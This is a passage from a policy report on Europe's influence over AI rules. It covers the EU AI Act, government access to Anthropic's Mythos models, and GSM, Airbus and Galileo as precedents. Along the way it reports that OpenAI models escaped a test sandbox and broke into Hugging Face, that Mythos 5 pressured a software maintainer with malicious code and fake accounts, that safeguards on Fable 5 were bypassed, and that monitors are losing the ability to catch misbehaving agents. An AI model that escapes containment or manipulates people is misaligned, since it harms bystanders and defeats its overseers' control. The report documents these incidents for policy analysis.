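This supports Leicht's description of what is achievable, but not necessarily his explanation. A parliament may regulate how banks use AI because it cannot regulate OpenAI, or because it already has a banking regulator and voters who worry about fraud. Schwab and colleagues lean towards the second view. They found that nearly four in five public bodies responsible for AI existed before they took on that role, and that rules tend to cover the companies those bodies already supervised.

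The mapping records legal texts, so it cannot test Leicht's claim about enforcement. It also ended three days before the Commission gained its powers over developers. The Act's influence abroad probably depends most on whether the EU is willing to use those powers.

### Delays and American pressure

The EU has weakened its example by postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, standalone systems, such as hiring software, have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. These are the rules foreign governments have been most willing to borrow, so Brazilian legislators can now reasonably ask to see how they work in Europe before adopting them.

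National governments have also been slow. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact for supervising the market but, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites, only eight member states had done so by March 2026. National authorities will have to enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the AI Office's powers over developers do not solve this problem.

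The United States has put pressure on the EU throughout this period. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. These threats were mainly about taxes and platform laws, but The Brussels Times notes that the White House has also presented AI regulation as a threat to American technological leadership. Mistral's inclusion suggests that having a national developer gives other governments a target for retaliation, a drawback that supporters of the idea rarely mention.

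American pressure does not explain the Omnibus well. The EU attributed the delays to late technical standards, which were a real problem. The rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American companies, yet the Omnibus left their start date alone, and the Commission received its enforcement powers on schedule. If Washington's threats had driven the amendment, one would expect it to have delayed those rules. The threats may still affect how firmly the Commission uses its powers, which outsiders would find much harder to see than a change in the law.

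### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office made its first formal move on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It sent developers a "Simple request for information", with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's company represents foreign AI providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then.

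Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the requests to Euractiv. The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models. It also wanted to know how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required form on training data or had not answered informal questions.

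Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said some developers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Companies must answer such requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their developers' control. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

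Both accounts may be right if the notice came after the post. In this episode, the Act added a step to an American developer's response to an accident that Europe had not previously required. That step does little good if the regulator learns nothing in time to act.

The Commission's language became firmer in September. On 1 September, Virkkunen said that it was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports. Ten days later, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over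 specific incidents.

A credible threat to recall a model could change what a developer does even if the Commission never carries it out. But its credibility depends on whether the EU would cut its own companies off from a leading model with no equivalent to offer them. This is where a European frontier developer would help most. The Commission doesn't need a European alternative to get answers about security and copyright, because a developer loses much less by answering than by leaving Europe.

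The Office has also opened a channel for complaints from the public, another for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Without these, a foreign regulator would depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. An engineer in San Francisco can now report a suspected breach to Brussels, though it is not known whether many will.

### Evidence that would settle it

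Researchers could test for a de facto effect by comparing the same product inside and outside Europe. They would send identical requests from Paris, São Paulo and Chicago, record which model version answered and what it refused, and repeat this after each new EU rule took effect. A rule might have had a global effect if refusals changed in all three cities at the same time, but not if they changed only in Paris. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, so for now even identifying the versions would take some work.

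Safety practices that users cannot see need a different test. One could identify the Code's requirements that went beyond a developer's earlier policy and check whether the developer adopted them worldwide after signing. The clause on outside evaluators is a good candidate because companies objected to it and SB 53 contains nothing similar. Meta is a useful comparison because it faces the same law but refused to sign the Code. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gave outside evaluators more access after signing and Meta did not, the Code would be a plausible cause. Other causes would still be difficult to rule out, given so few companies and new laws in several American states.

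The requests of August 2026 offer a simpler test. Before using its formal powers, the Commission was unsatisfied with more than 30 companies on copyright. Anyone can check how many of them have since published a proper summary of their training data, and whether companies that faced no request also improved. If most of the 30 complied within a few months, that would be good evidence that the EU can make foreign developers do something they had resisted. The AI Office could make a similar check possible for security by publishing how many developers strengthened their protections after it questioned them, without revealing trade secrets.

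Drafting records would be the best evidence of whether the EU Act changed foreign laws. Similar wording shows that a legislature read the Act, but not that it would not have legislated otherwise. For example, a record of how South Korean officials chose their threshold could show whether they loosened the EU's rules or started from the American figure and added European duties.

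## Can governments without a frontier developer see and test the models?

A government that wants a developer to fix a dangerous model first has to find out what the model can do. In 2026 several governments tried to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain had a respected testing institute, the EU had a large market and a new law, and the United States was home to the developer. The access each one got gives a rough idea of how much each advantage helped, although the three differ in other ways too.

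### Britain gets in first

In April Anthropic judged the first version, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

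Most European agencies had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI published about Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

The AI Act did not help much. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft it, told Politico that Anthropic had no binding duties for Mythos because it had not put the model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines do cover some models that a company uses only internally, such as those essential to a service it sells in the EU. But duties that begin with a sale are generally weakest for models that a developer thinks are too dangerous to sell.

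In May George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model that could also find and exploit vulnerabilities. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. A Commission spokesman said the EU would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

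OpenAI's offer suggests that a large customer can benefit from competition between foreign developers without having one of its own. Anthropic relented in June and agreed to give ENISA access. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the agency had petitioned the company for weeks.

### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, for selected defenders, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, including Americans.

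The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A White House official gave a different account, telling Politico that officials had begged Anthropic "for hours to work with us" before resorting to export controls, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

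The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also now treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

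Dragos and Cisco, which had joined the programme early, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption but did not get one. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reprints an American official's remark to the New York Post that an exemption even for a G7 ally would be "completely illogical". The remark was reasonable given the order's stated purpose, because if the safeguards really were broken, a British user could exploit that as easily as anyone else. But it also meant that neither Britain's close alliance with the United States nor its three years of testing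 American models could secure an exemption while the order was in force.

The first relaxation came on 26 June, when a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 if employed by one of these partners, but not if employed by a British power company. On the same day, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were.

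The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. Britain got it back at the same time as everyone else. Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on giving others access.

### Autumn

AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, but ENISA had to wait until September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. According to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to include others.

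In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Astra too. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, so the version of Mythos it was testing was already out of date.

| | Main asset | Mythos Preview, spring | Order of 12 June | Mythos 5.1, early September |
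|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hosts the developer | Government had access | American organisations got Mythos 5 back first | American organisations had access |
| Britain | Testing institute | AISI tested it | White House refused an exemption | AISI had no access before release |
| EU | Large market and the AI Act | Most agencies had no access | ENISA lost access | ENISA had only the older Mythos 5 |

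People disagreed about whether September was the start of a trend. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come" and thought no British strategy should rely on AISI for more than two years. TNW's proposed test was whether Anthropic's next frontier model would reach AISI before release.

AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published on 2 December, draws on its pre-release tests of models, including Mythos 5.2. The paper found that other software is becoming less able to catch AI agents when they misbehave. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report on the model, also includes a section on AISI's testing. So far Mythos 5.1 looks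 like an exception, but one more release is not much evidence against a forecast about the next two years.

### Why some got access and others did not

Technical skill probably explains most of the difference between Britain and the EU in April. AISI had a large technical staff and a record of useful work with developers. By The Decoder's count, it had tested at least 16 models, though only three before their public launch. AISI can also run the same test on unreleased models from competing companies, so a developer can learn things from its results that it can't learn from its own tests. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the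 first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The EU's AI Office had a safety unit, but it had trouble hiring the right people. In autumn 2025 it had still not filled some key leadership posts. EU pay scales left little room to compete with private companies, whereas AISI can pay more than standard civil service rates. Recruitment also took so many months that some candidates accepted other jobs. In April 2026 Politico reported that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few staff, and too little authority within the EU, to respond to a major crisis. The EU could fix these problems without training a model, and doing so would cost less than training one.

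METR's experience also suggests that a tester can earn access through skill. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models but does not build frontier ones. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.1 cites its findings, and METR had recorded its first observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before release (METR, 2026). It did this under an unpaid agreement, using remote access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, but METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

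But METR is American, and skill does not explain why Anthropic did not choose AISI to test Mythos 5.1. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, the American government's testing centre. If Anthropic had chosen testers by ability alone, AISI should have been among its first choices.

A more mundane possibility is that Anthropic did not want to give AISI a model even stronger than Mythos 5 after AISI's own cybersecurity tests went wrong. In July, AI agents in those tests took actions against real people who were not involved. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) dates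 the restart of most testing to around 1 October, so Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause. However, OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra during the same pause, despite rating Astra's cyber capabilities as "critical". Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

American politics may be the better explanation. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls in June, Anthropic promised designated American government partners expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their evaluators, and computing power for their research. It made no similar promise to Britain. According to the Financial Times, British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist in line with the Trump administration. McBride suggests that Washington could come to see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. But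 if Washington objected to foreign testing in September, it had apparently stopped objecting by the time AISI tested Mythos 5.2.

The effect of the EU's new legal powers is harder to assess. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier. The American order could account for much of the delay. ENISA also doesn't enforce the AI Act; its job is to help protect European networks. At most, the powers helped before they took effect, since the Commission had said in May that it would use them if it had to.

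The law may give the EU more leverage now than it did in the spring. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic sells Fable in the EU. The AI Office could argue that its right to evaluate a general-purpose model also covers Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it has placed only Fable on the European market.

Alliances can at least help governments share what they learn. AISI agreed in May to exchange research findings with Australia's institute, and on 30 June Britain and Germany published a joint statement on studying the risks of advanced AI. A government with no access to the models might learn from British tests through such agreements. But it could not choose the tests, and it would lose this source if AISI lost its own access.

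None of these explanations accounts for the whole year. In April, Anthropic decided who got Mythos Preview, and it seems to have chosen among governments based on their skill. In June, the American government overrode the company, and no foreign government's skill, law or friendship made any difference.

### What a home-built model would have changed

After the June shutdown, President Macron said France would not buy models that someone else could switch off overnight, and Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". They were mainly concerned about being able to use models. A European frontier model would have let hospitals, companies and researchers keep working during the 19-day shutdown if it had been good enough and they had already set it up as a substitute.

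A European model as capable as Mythos would also have helped somewhat with defence. ENISA wanted Mythos partly to find weaknesses in European systems before attackers did, and a European equivalent could have done that too. Even a weaker model might have been useful. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. Anthropic's finding that several older models could reproduce the Amazon results also suggests that weaker models can help.

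A home-built model would have done much less to help Europeans inspect Mythos. A regulator can't learn what an American model can do by testing a French one, and attackers may use either. The engineers who built the French model would make better evaluators, but they would still need Anthropic's permission or a legal order to examine Mythos. Having Google DeepMind's laboratory in London did not get Britain an exemption in June or access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

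A government can miss problems even when the developer is based in its country. The American government had worked with Anthropic on testing for nearly two years, yet it learned of the Fable 5 bypass from Amazon's research. It did have the power to act on the news within days.

European evaluators could build some of their skill without anyone's permission by testing open-weight models, which are only months behind the leaders. CEPS argues that the AI Office should be able to assess models' offensive cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. Practice on open-weight models would not reveal what the newest American models can do, but the Office would have competent testers ready when it did get access. That might persuade developers to grant access sooner.

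### Does testing change the models?

Access to a model gives a government information it can use at home, even if the developer changes nothing. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already acted on AISI's findings about Mythos Preview. But testing counts as influence over AI norms only if it changes what a developer does.

The clearest case from 2026 comes from the United States. After the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique they had used. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and Anthropic says it stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, users worldwide got the new classifier, along with more mistaken refusals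 of harmless coding requests.

So outside testing changed a product for everyone, including Europeans. But the model was switched off at the time, and the American government was deciding when it could return. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, so it probably would not have made the change as quickly, or at all, just because someone asked.

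AISI's July incident seems to have had a subtler effect. Anthropic did its own analysis of how Mythos 5 had behaved. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' conduct in cybersecurity tests. AISI's report was one of several such disclosures, so it probably contributed to the new rating. It is unclear whether the report also led Anthropic to train later models differently.

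AISI does not try to force such changes. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help develop best practice that could later inform technical standards. This approach probably helps keep developers cooperative, but Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, sees it as the basic flaw because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

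Newton-Rex is right about enforcement, but voluntary access still gives a government some influence. Before AISI existed, developers did not routinely show unreleased models to a foreign government. Several now do, and newspapers reported it when Anthropic once did not show AISI a model before release. Pre-release testing is therefore a norm, and Britain helped to establish it without having a frontier developer. The norm is weak, since Anthropic could ignore it without penalty or explanation.

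### Evidence from a compelled test

The first compelled evaluation under the AI Act would show whether legal powers can replace developers' voluntary cooperation. The result would be clear only if the AI Office demanded a model that the developer had declined to share. If the developer handed it over within weeks, the EU would have a working power to compel access, which Britain lacks. If the Office then found a fault and the developer fixed it for users everywhere, a bloc with no frontier developer would have used law to change a frontier model. If the developer instead gave only limited access, or spent a year in court while newer models came out, that would support the view that legal powers achieve little without cooperation.

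Even a successful evaluation would not show what happens if Washington objects. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let European evaluators use Mythos 5, whatever EU law required. If an American court rules in the Canadian-linked lawsuit that remote use of a model is not an export, Washington will lose the legal tool it used in June, unless Congress passes a pending bill that would let the government control remote access.

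Better records would be enough to answer this question for Britain. AISI could publish a list of the models it asked to test, when it received each one, whether the developer removed the safeguards for testing, and which faults the developer fixed before release. Over several releases, the list would show how often developers refuse the institute access and how often its work changes a model before the public uses it.

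## European projects that produced a lasting product: GSM, Airbus and Galileo

European governments backed large technology projects long before AI, and some are old enough to show whether a successful product brought influence over rules abroad. Three produced something that lasted: the GSM mobile phone standard, Airbus airliners and the Galileo navigation satellites. Europeans agreed on the rules for GSM before any company had a finished product to sell.

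### GSM and the promise to buy

In 1982 Europe's telephone services were monopolies, and strict regulation made it legally difficult to use a mobile phone abroad. *The Road To GSM* (Haug, 2007) describes a "very fragmented market". That year Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a group to write a new standard at CEPT, the body through which Europe's telephone administrations cooperated. Haug chaired the group, called the Groupe Spécial Mobile, from which GSM took its name. According to *From Concept To Reality* (Dupuis, 2007), operators from 13 countries then spent five years designing the system and choosing its basic technologies. They expected a common standard to make equipment cheaper, through larger production runs, and to let customers use their phones across borders.

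The plan almost failed. Trials in 1986 had shown that digital transmission worked, but France and Germany were tempted by a different radio technology, and the common proposal collapsed at a meeting in 1987. Stephen Temple helped to rescue it by arranging a call between British and German ministers, according to a summary of his talk by Cambridge Wireless, an industry network. Ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Britain then met in Bonn and signed a declaration supporting GSM, according to the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*. They also called on operators to sign their own agreement.

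On 7 September 1987, 15 operators from 13 countries agreed in Copenhagen that their next networks would use the common GSM standard and open in 1991, according to a company history by Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. The agreement gave manufacturers a deadline and a market large enough to plan their investments. Governments contributed radio frequencies, which a European directive reserved for GSM that year. No single public budget paid for the project, so its cost is hard to compare with that of a satellite system or a frontier model.

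Manufacturers became full partners only after the main choices had been made. They joined the operators in ETSI, the new European telecommunications standards institute, to write the detailed specifications. Another of Ericsson's histories describes three Nokia vice-presidents visiting Trondheim, Norway, where a laboratory had developed part of the chosen technology. They wanted to buy it, but a researcher there told them he was sure that was impossible. Nokia later did very well out of GSM, but at that point it was trying to catch up with a decision its customers had made.

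The manufacturers still mattered, because operators could not have opened networks without equipment. Nordic companies and administrations also had experience from NMT, an earlier mobile network that several Nordic countries shared. In a doctoral history of NMT and GSM, Manninen attributes the Nordic lead mainly to a belief that technology had to serve society's needs. That belief may have contributed, but experience of running one network across several countries was probably just as useful.

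### From a European standard to a global one

By the end of 1993, 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the Copenhagen agreement, according to Ericsson. *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), published by the operators' association GSMA, reported that GSM served more than 2.5 billion people in 218 countries and territories. Most of these operators were outside the EU and had no legal duty to use a European standard. They could buy equipment that many suppliers already made, and their customers could use their phones abroad.

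Japan never introduced GSM, and the United States adopted a rival standard, CDMA, in 1993. GSM broke through in America only after Ericsson persuaded AT&T Wireless to switch, an effort that lasted from 1997 to 1999. This is Ericsson's own account, but a manufacturer with something to sell could plausibly persuade an American operator more easily than a standards committee could.

The next generation of mobile networks, UMTS, was based partly on the GSM specifications. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from Europe, Asia and North America, took over both standards. A timeline by 3GPP (2007) shows it issuing joint releases for GSM and UMTS from 2001. Europe gave up sole control of its standard in return for a share in deciding a global one. Ericsson and Nokia presumably gained influence in 3GPP from their experience building GSM equipment, but they had a European standard to build on because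 operators had first agreed on one.

GSM therefore gave Europe a say over how phones connect in most of the world, mainly through the agreed standard and the guaranteed market. Frontier AI lacks the conditions that made this possible. Fifteen operators could represent most of Europe's demand for mobile networks, whereas businesses and individuals each choose their own AI models. A model can also work without following a safety standard, but a phone must follow its network's standard to work. GSM took nine years from the first proposal to the planned opening, while a frontier model can lose its lead within weeks.

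Governments could still make a smaller version of the telephone monopolies' promise to buy. European health services and defence ministries, for example, could commit to buying only models that had passed a common test by a fixed date. Their purchases make up a small part of a developer's sales, so they would have less influence than the monopolies had, but they could do this without training a model.

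### Airbus and its repayable loans

Airbus began as a European attempt to compete with American makers of large airliners. A new airliner costs billions to develop before the first sale, and one failure can ruin a company. France, Germany, Spain and Britain therefore helped pay for design and development through "launch aid".

Airbus typically repaid this aid through a charge on each aircraft it sold. In a hypothetical example, a government lends €1 billion and collects €2.5 million on each of the first 400 aircraft. The government recovers the full €1 billion, without interest, if the company sells all 400, but only €250 million if it sells 100. A commercial lender would demand a high interest rate for that risk. The governments charged less, and that discount was a large part of the subsidy the United States objected to.

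The American complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) alleged "more than 300 separate instances of subsidization" of Airbus over almost forty years, according to a case summary by the NUS Centre for International Law (2021). In May 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a finding that some of these subsidies had caused "serious prejudice" to American interests. These included loans for models from the original A300 to the A380, according to the WTO summary that beSpacific reproduces. The US Trade Representative's *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies* put the face value of launch aid at about $15 billion. Face value counts everything the governments lent, including what Airbus repaid, so the cost to taxpayers was lower.

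A later WTO panel agreed with the United States that Airbus could not have launched its A350 without the earlier aid. But it rejected the claim that the measures were "prohibited import substitution subsidies", and Airbus said the ruling confirmed that Europe's way of working with the industry was acceptable (50SkyShades). In 2018 the Appellate Body found that Europe had still not fully corrected its loans for the A350 and A380 (AIN, *WTO Ruling Calls on EU To Correct Airbus Subsidy ‘Errors’*, 2018).

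These findings are good evidence that public money can create a lasting competitor. They are little evidence of influence over rules abroad, and in this dispute an international body instead limited how European governments could finance their own company. The subsidy agreement covers goods, so it might not apply to an AI model sold as an online service. Washington could still retaliate in other ways, as it threatened to do when it named Mistral in the dispute over digital taxes.

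The loans also suited aircraft better than they would suit AI. An airliner can sell for decades, which gives a government time to recover its money, while a frontier model may earn most of its revenue in the months before a better one replaces it. Launch aid was also much smaller, with a face value of about $15 billion over four decades. Leicht's estimate for a frontier AI project is about 33 times as much over four years.

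### Who could ground the 737 MAX

Building aircraft gives Europe one formal advantage in regulation. The aviation authority where a company designs an aircraft has primary responsibility for approving the design, and authorities elsewhere rely heavily on its work. For Airbus that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), so countries that buy Airbus aircraft depend partly on European judgements about safety. For Boeing it is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which EASA (2019) describes as "representing the State of Design" for the 737 MAX.

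A regulator without this advantage could still ground that aircraft. On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China, Australia and Singapore grounded the aircraft before Europe did, according to Fortune (2019). Britain followed on 12 March, and that evening EASA suspended all flights of the two affected models in Europe. A separate directive, EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), applied to foreign airlines flying into, within or out of EU territory.

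After the European ban, the FAA repeated that it saw no safety issue, Fortune reported. But on 13 March Boeing (2019) recommended suspending the global fleet of 371 aircraft, though it said it still had "full confidence" in their safety. The FAA grounded them the same day.

Australia and Singapore don't build large airliners, and China did not yet have a comparable jet in airline service. All three acted before EASA, so a regulator evidently needed only control over its airspace, not a national manufacturer, to ground a foreign aircraft. Europe's decision probably put more pressure on Boeing than Singapore's did, but Europe's market size could explain that just as well as its experience with Airbus.

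That experience is more likely to matter when a regulator decides whether an aircraft can fly again than when it decides to ground it. Two crashes were enough to justify a precautionary ban before investigators knew the cause. Judging whether a redesigned control system is safe takes engineers who understand such systems, and EASA has practice at that from certifying Airbus aircraft.

An AI regulator could also suspend a foreign model without having a developer at home, especially if several governments acted in the same week. But suspending a model would be harder than grounding an aircraft. The danger is obvious after an aircraft has crashed twice, whereas a model's ability to help with a cyberattack may appear only in tests that outsiders cannot run. Airlines could also put other aircraft on their most important routes, while a hospital that had built its software around one model might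 take months to switch. The lack of a European frontier developer would therefore matter more for the AI Office's threats of a recall than the lack of a European manufacturer would for a ban on one type of aircraft.

### Galileo's cost and delay

Galileo was Europe's alternative to the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the American military controls. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States limited the accuracy available to civilians to about 100 metres. It stopped degrading the signal in May 2000 but could have started again. Hein, an engineer who represented Germany in the programme's study groups, writes in the *Inside Galileo* columns that officials exaggerated many of the expected benefits. The two motives Hein finds sound were ending dependence on GPS and making Europe a provider of advanced technology, not setting rules for other countries.

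In 2000 the European Commission expected Galileo to cost €3.33 billion, including €1.8 billion from taxpayers, and to begin commercial operation in 2008. The estimate later rose to €5.58 billion, all of it public money, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). By then development was five years late. The Commission had hoped that a private operator would finance most of the deployment and recover its money from users, but negotiations stalled in early 2007. The auditors called the planned partnership unrealistic.

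They also blamed governments for protecting their national industries. In the second half of 2005, a dispute over which companies would join the consortium and which countries would host its control centres and headquarters held up the negotiations and the technical work. No one had enough authority to overrule the governments. The national sponsors of a European AI project would face the same temptation when choosing where to put its data centres.

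Costs continued to rise. France's Court of Auditors later put them at $14.2 billion, against an original budget of $5 billion, according to the trade publication Spatial Source. Galileo began initial services in 2016, but its encrypted service for governments was still only approaching its first operational stage in July 2026, according to Mitchell's *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (2026). The system does work, though, with two more satellites joining it that month, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026), and billions of people using its signals.

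### How the prospect of Galileo changed the talks

Galileo affected American policy before Europe had launched any of its satellites. According to *Galileo*, Gleason's (2009) doctoral thesis on the programme, the United States objected that the system would compete with GPS commercially, make it harder for the American military to control satellite navigation in a war, and perhaps weaken NATO.

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, urged European defence ministers in a letter to take his concerns to their transport ministers, who were about to meet to discuss Galileo. SpaceDaily quotes the European transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complaining of "pressure exerted by the United States". The United States also wanted the EU to accept five principles before technical talks began, including open access to the European market and no interference with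 GPS. Gleason points out that if the EU had agreed, it would have had little left to negotiate with.

The hardest dispute was over Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. Europe planned to transmit it on the same frequencies as a future American military signal, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. A European official said that without this overlap the Americans could act "without any consultation at all".

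On 26 March 2002, EU transport ministers approved Galileo's development. Gleason argues that until then the United States had not taken the need to cooperate very seriously, apparently because it doubted that Europeans would agree on funding. It now accepted that Galileo would probably be built and offered to resume talks that had broken off the previous October. An opinion article in The Space Review likewise says that Washington turned to limiting Galileo's harm to GPS once it realised the system would probably go ahead.

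Europe also had a legal claim to the frequencies it wanted, secured in 2000 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The claim would lapse if Europe did not use the frequencies by early 2006. Europe launched its first experimental satellite in December 2005, mainly to transmit on them before the deadline.

The European Union and the United States signed a treaty on 26 June 2004. The text, in EUR-Lex's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011), shows that both made concessions, though not equal ones.

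| Issue | European position | American position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted government signal | Overlap the future American military signal | Keep the two apart | Europe moved its signal |
| Open signal for the public | A design Europe considered more accurate | A simpler design, less likely to interfere with the military signal | The American design as a shared starting point, which both sides would improve |
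| Requiring people in Europe to use Galileo | Keep the option | Let users choose | Each side must consult the other before any such rule |
| Later changes to signals | No agreed procedure | No agreed procedure | Each side must notify the other, which has three months to raise security or interference concerns |

Why Europe moved its government signal is unclear. In late 2002, every NATO member except France had stressed the importance of the American military signal, and Gleason suspects this had some effect. American negotiators declined to explain, citing the sensitivity of the subject.

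De Palacio said the deal recognised "both sides as equal partners", SpaceDaily reported in February 2004. That was a generous description of the military terms, because the treaty measured Galileo's signals against security criteria in classified documents that Commission staff could see only under restrictions. The EU also had to consult Washington before requiring anyone to use Galileo, so building the system led Europe to accept a limit on its own power to regulate. But the United States accepted the same duties, and Europe gained a formal right to raise concerns about future GPS signals.

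### A European design in American satellites

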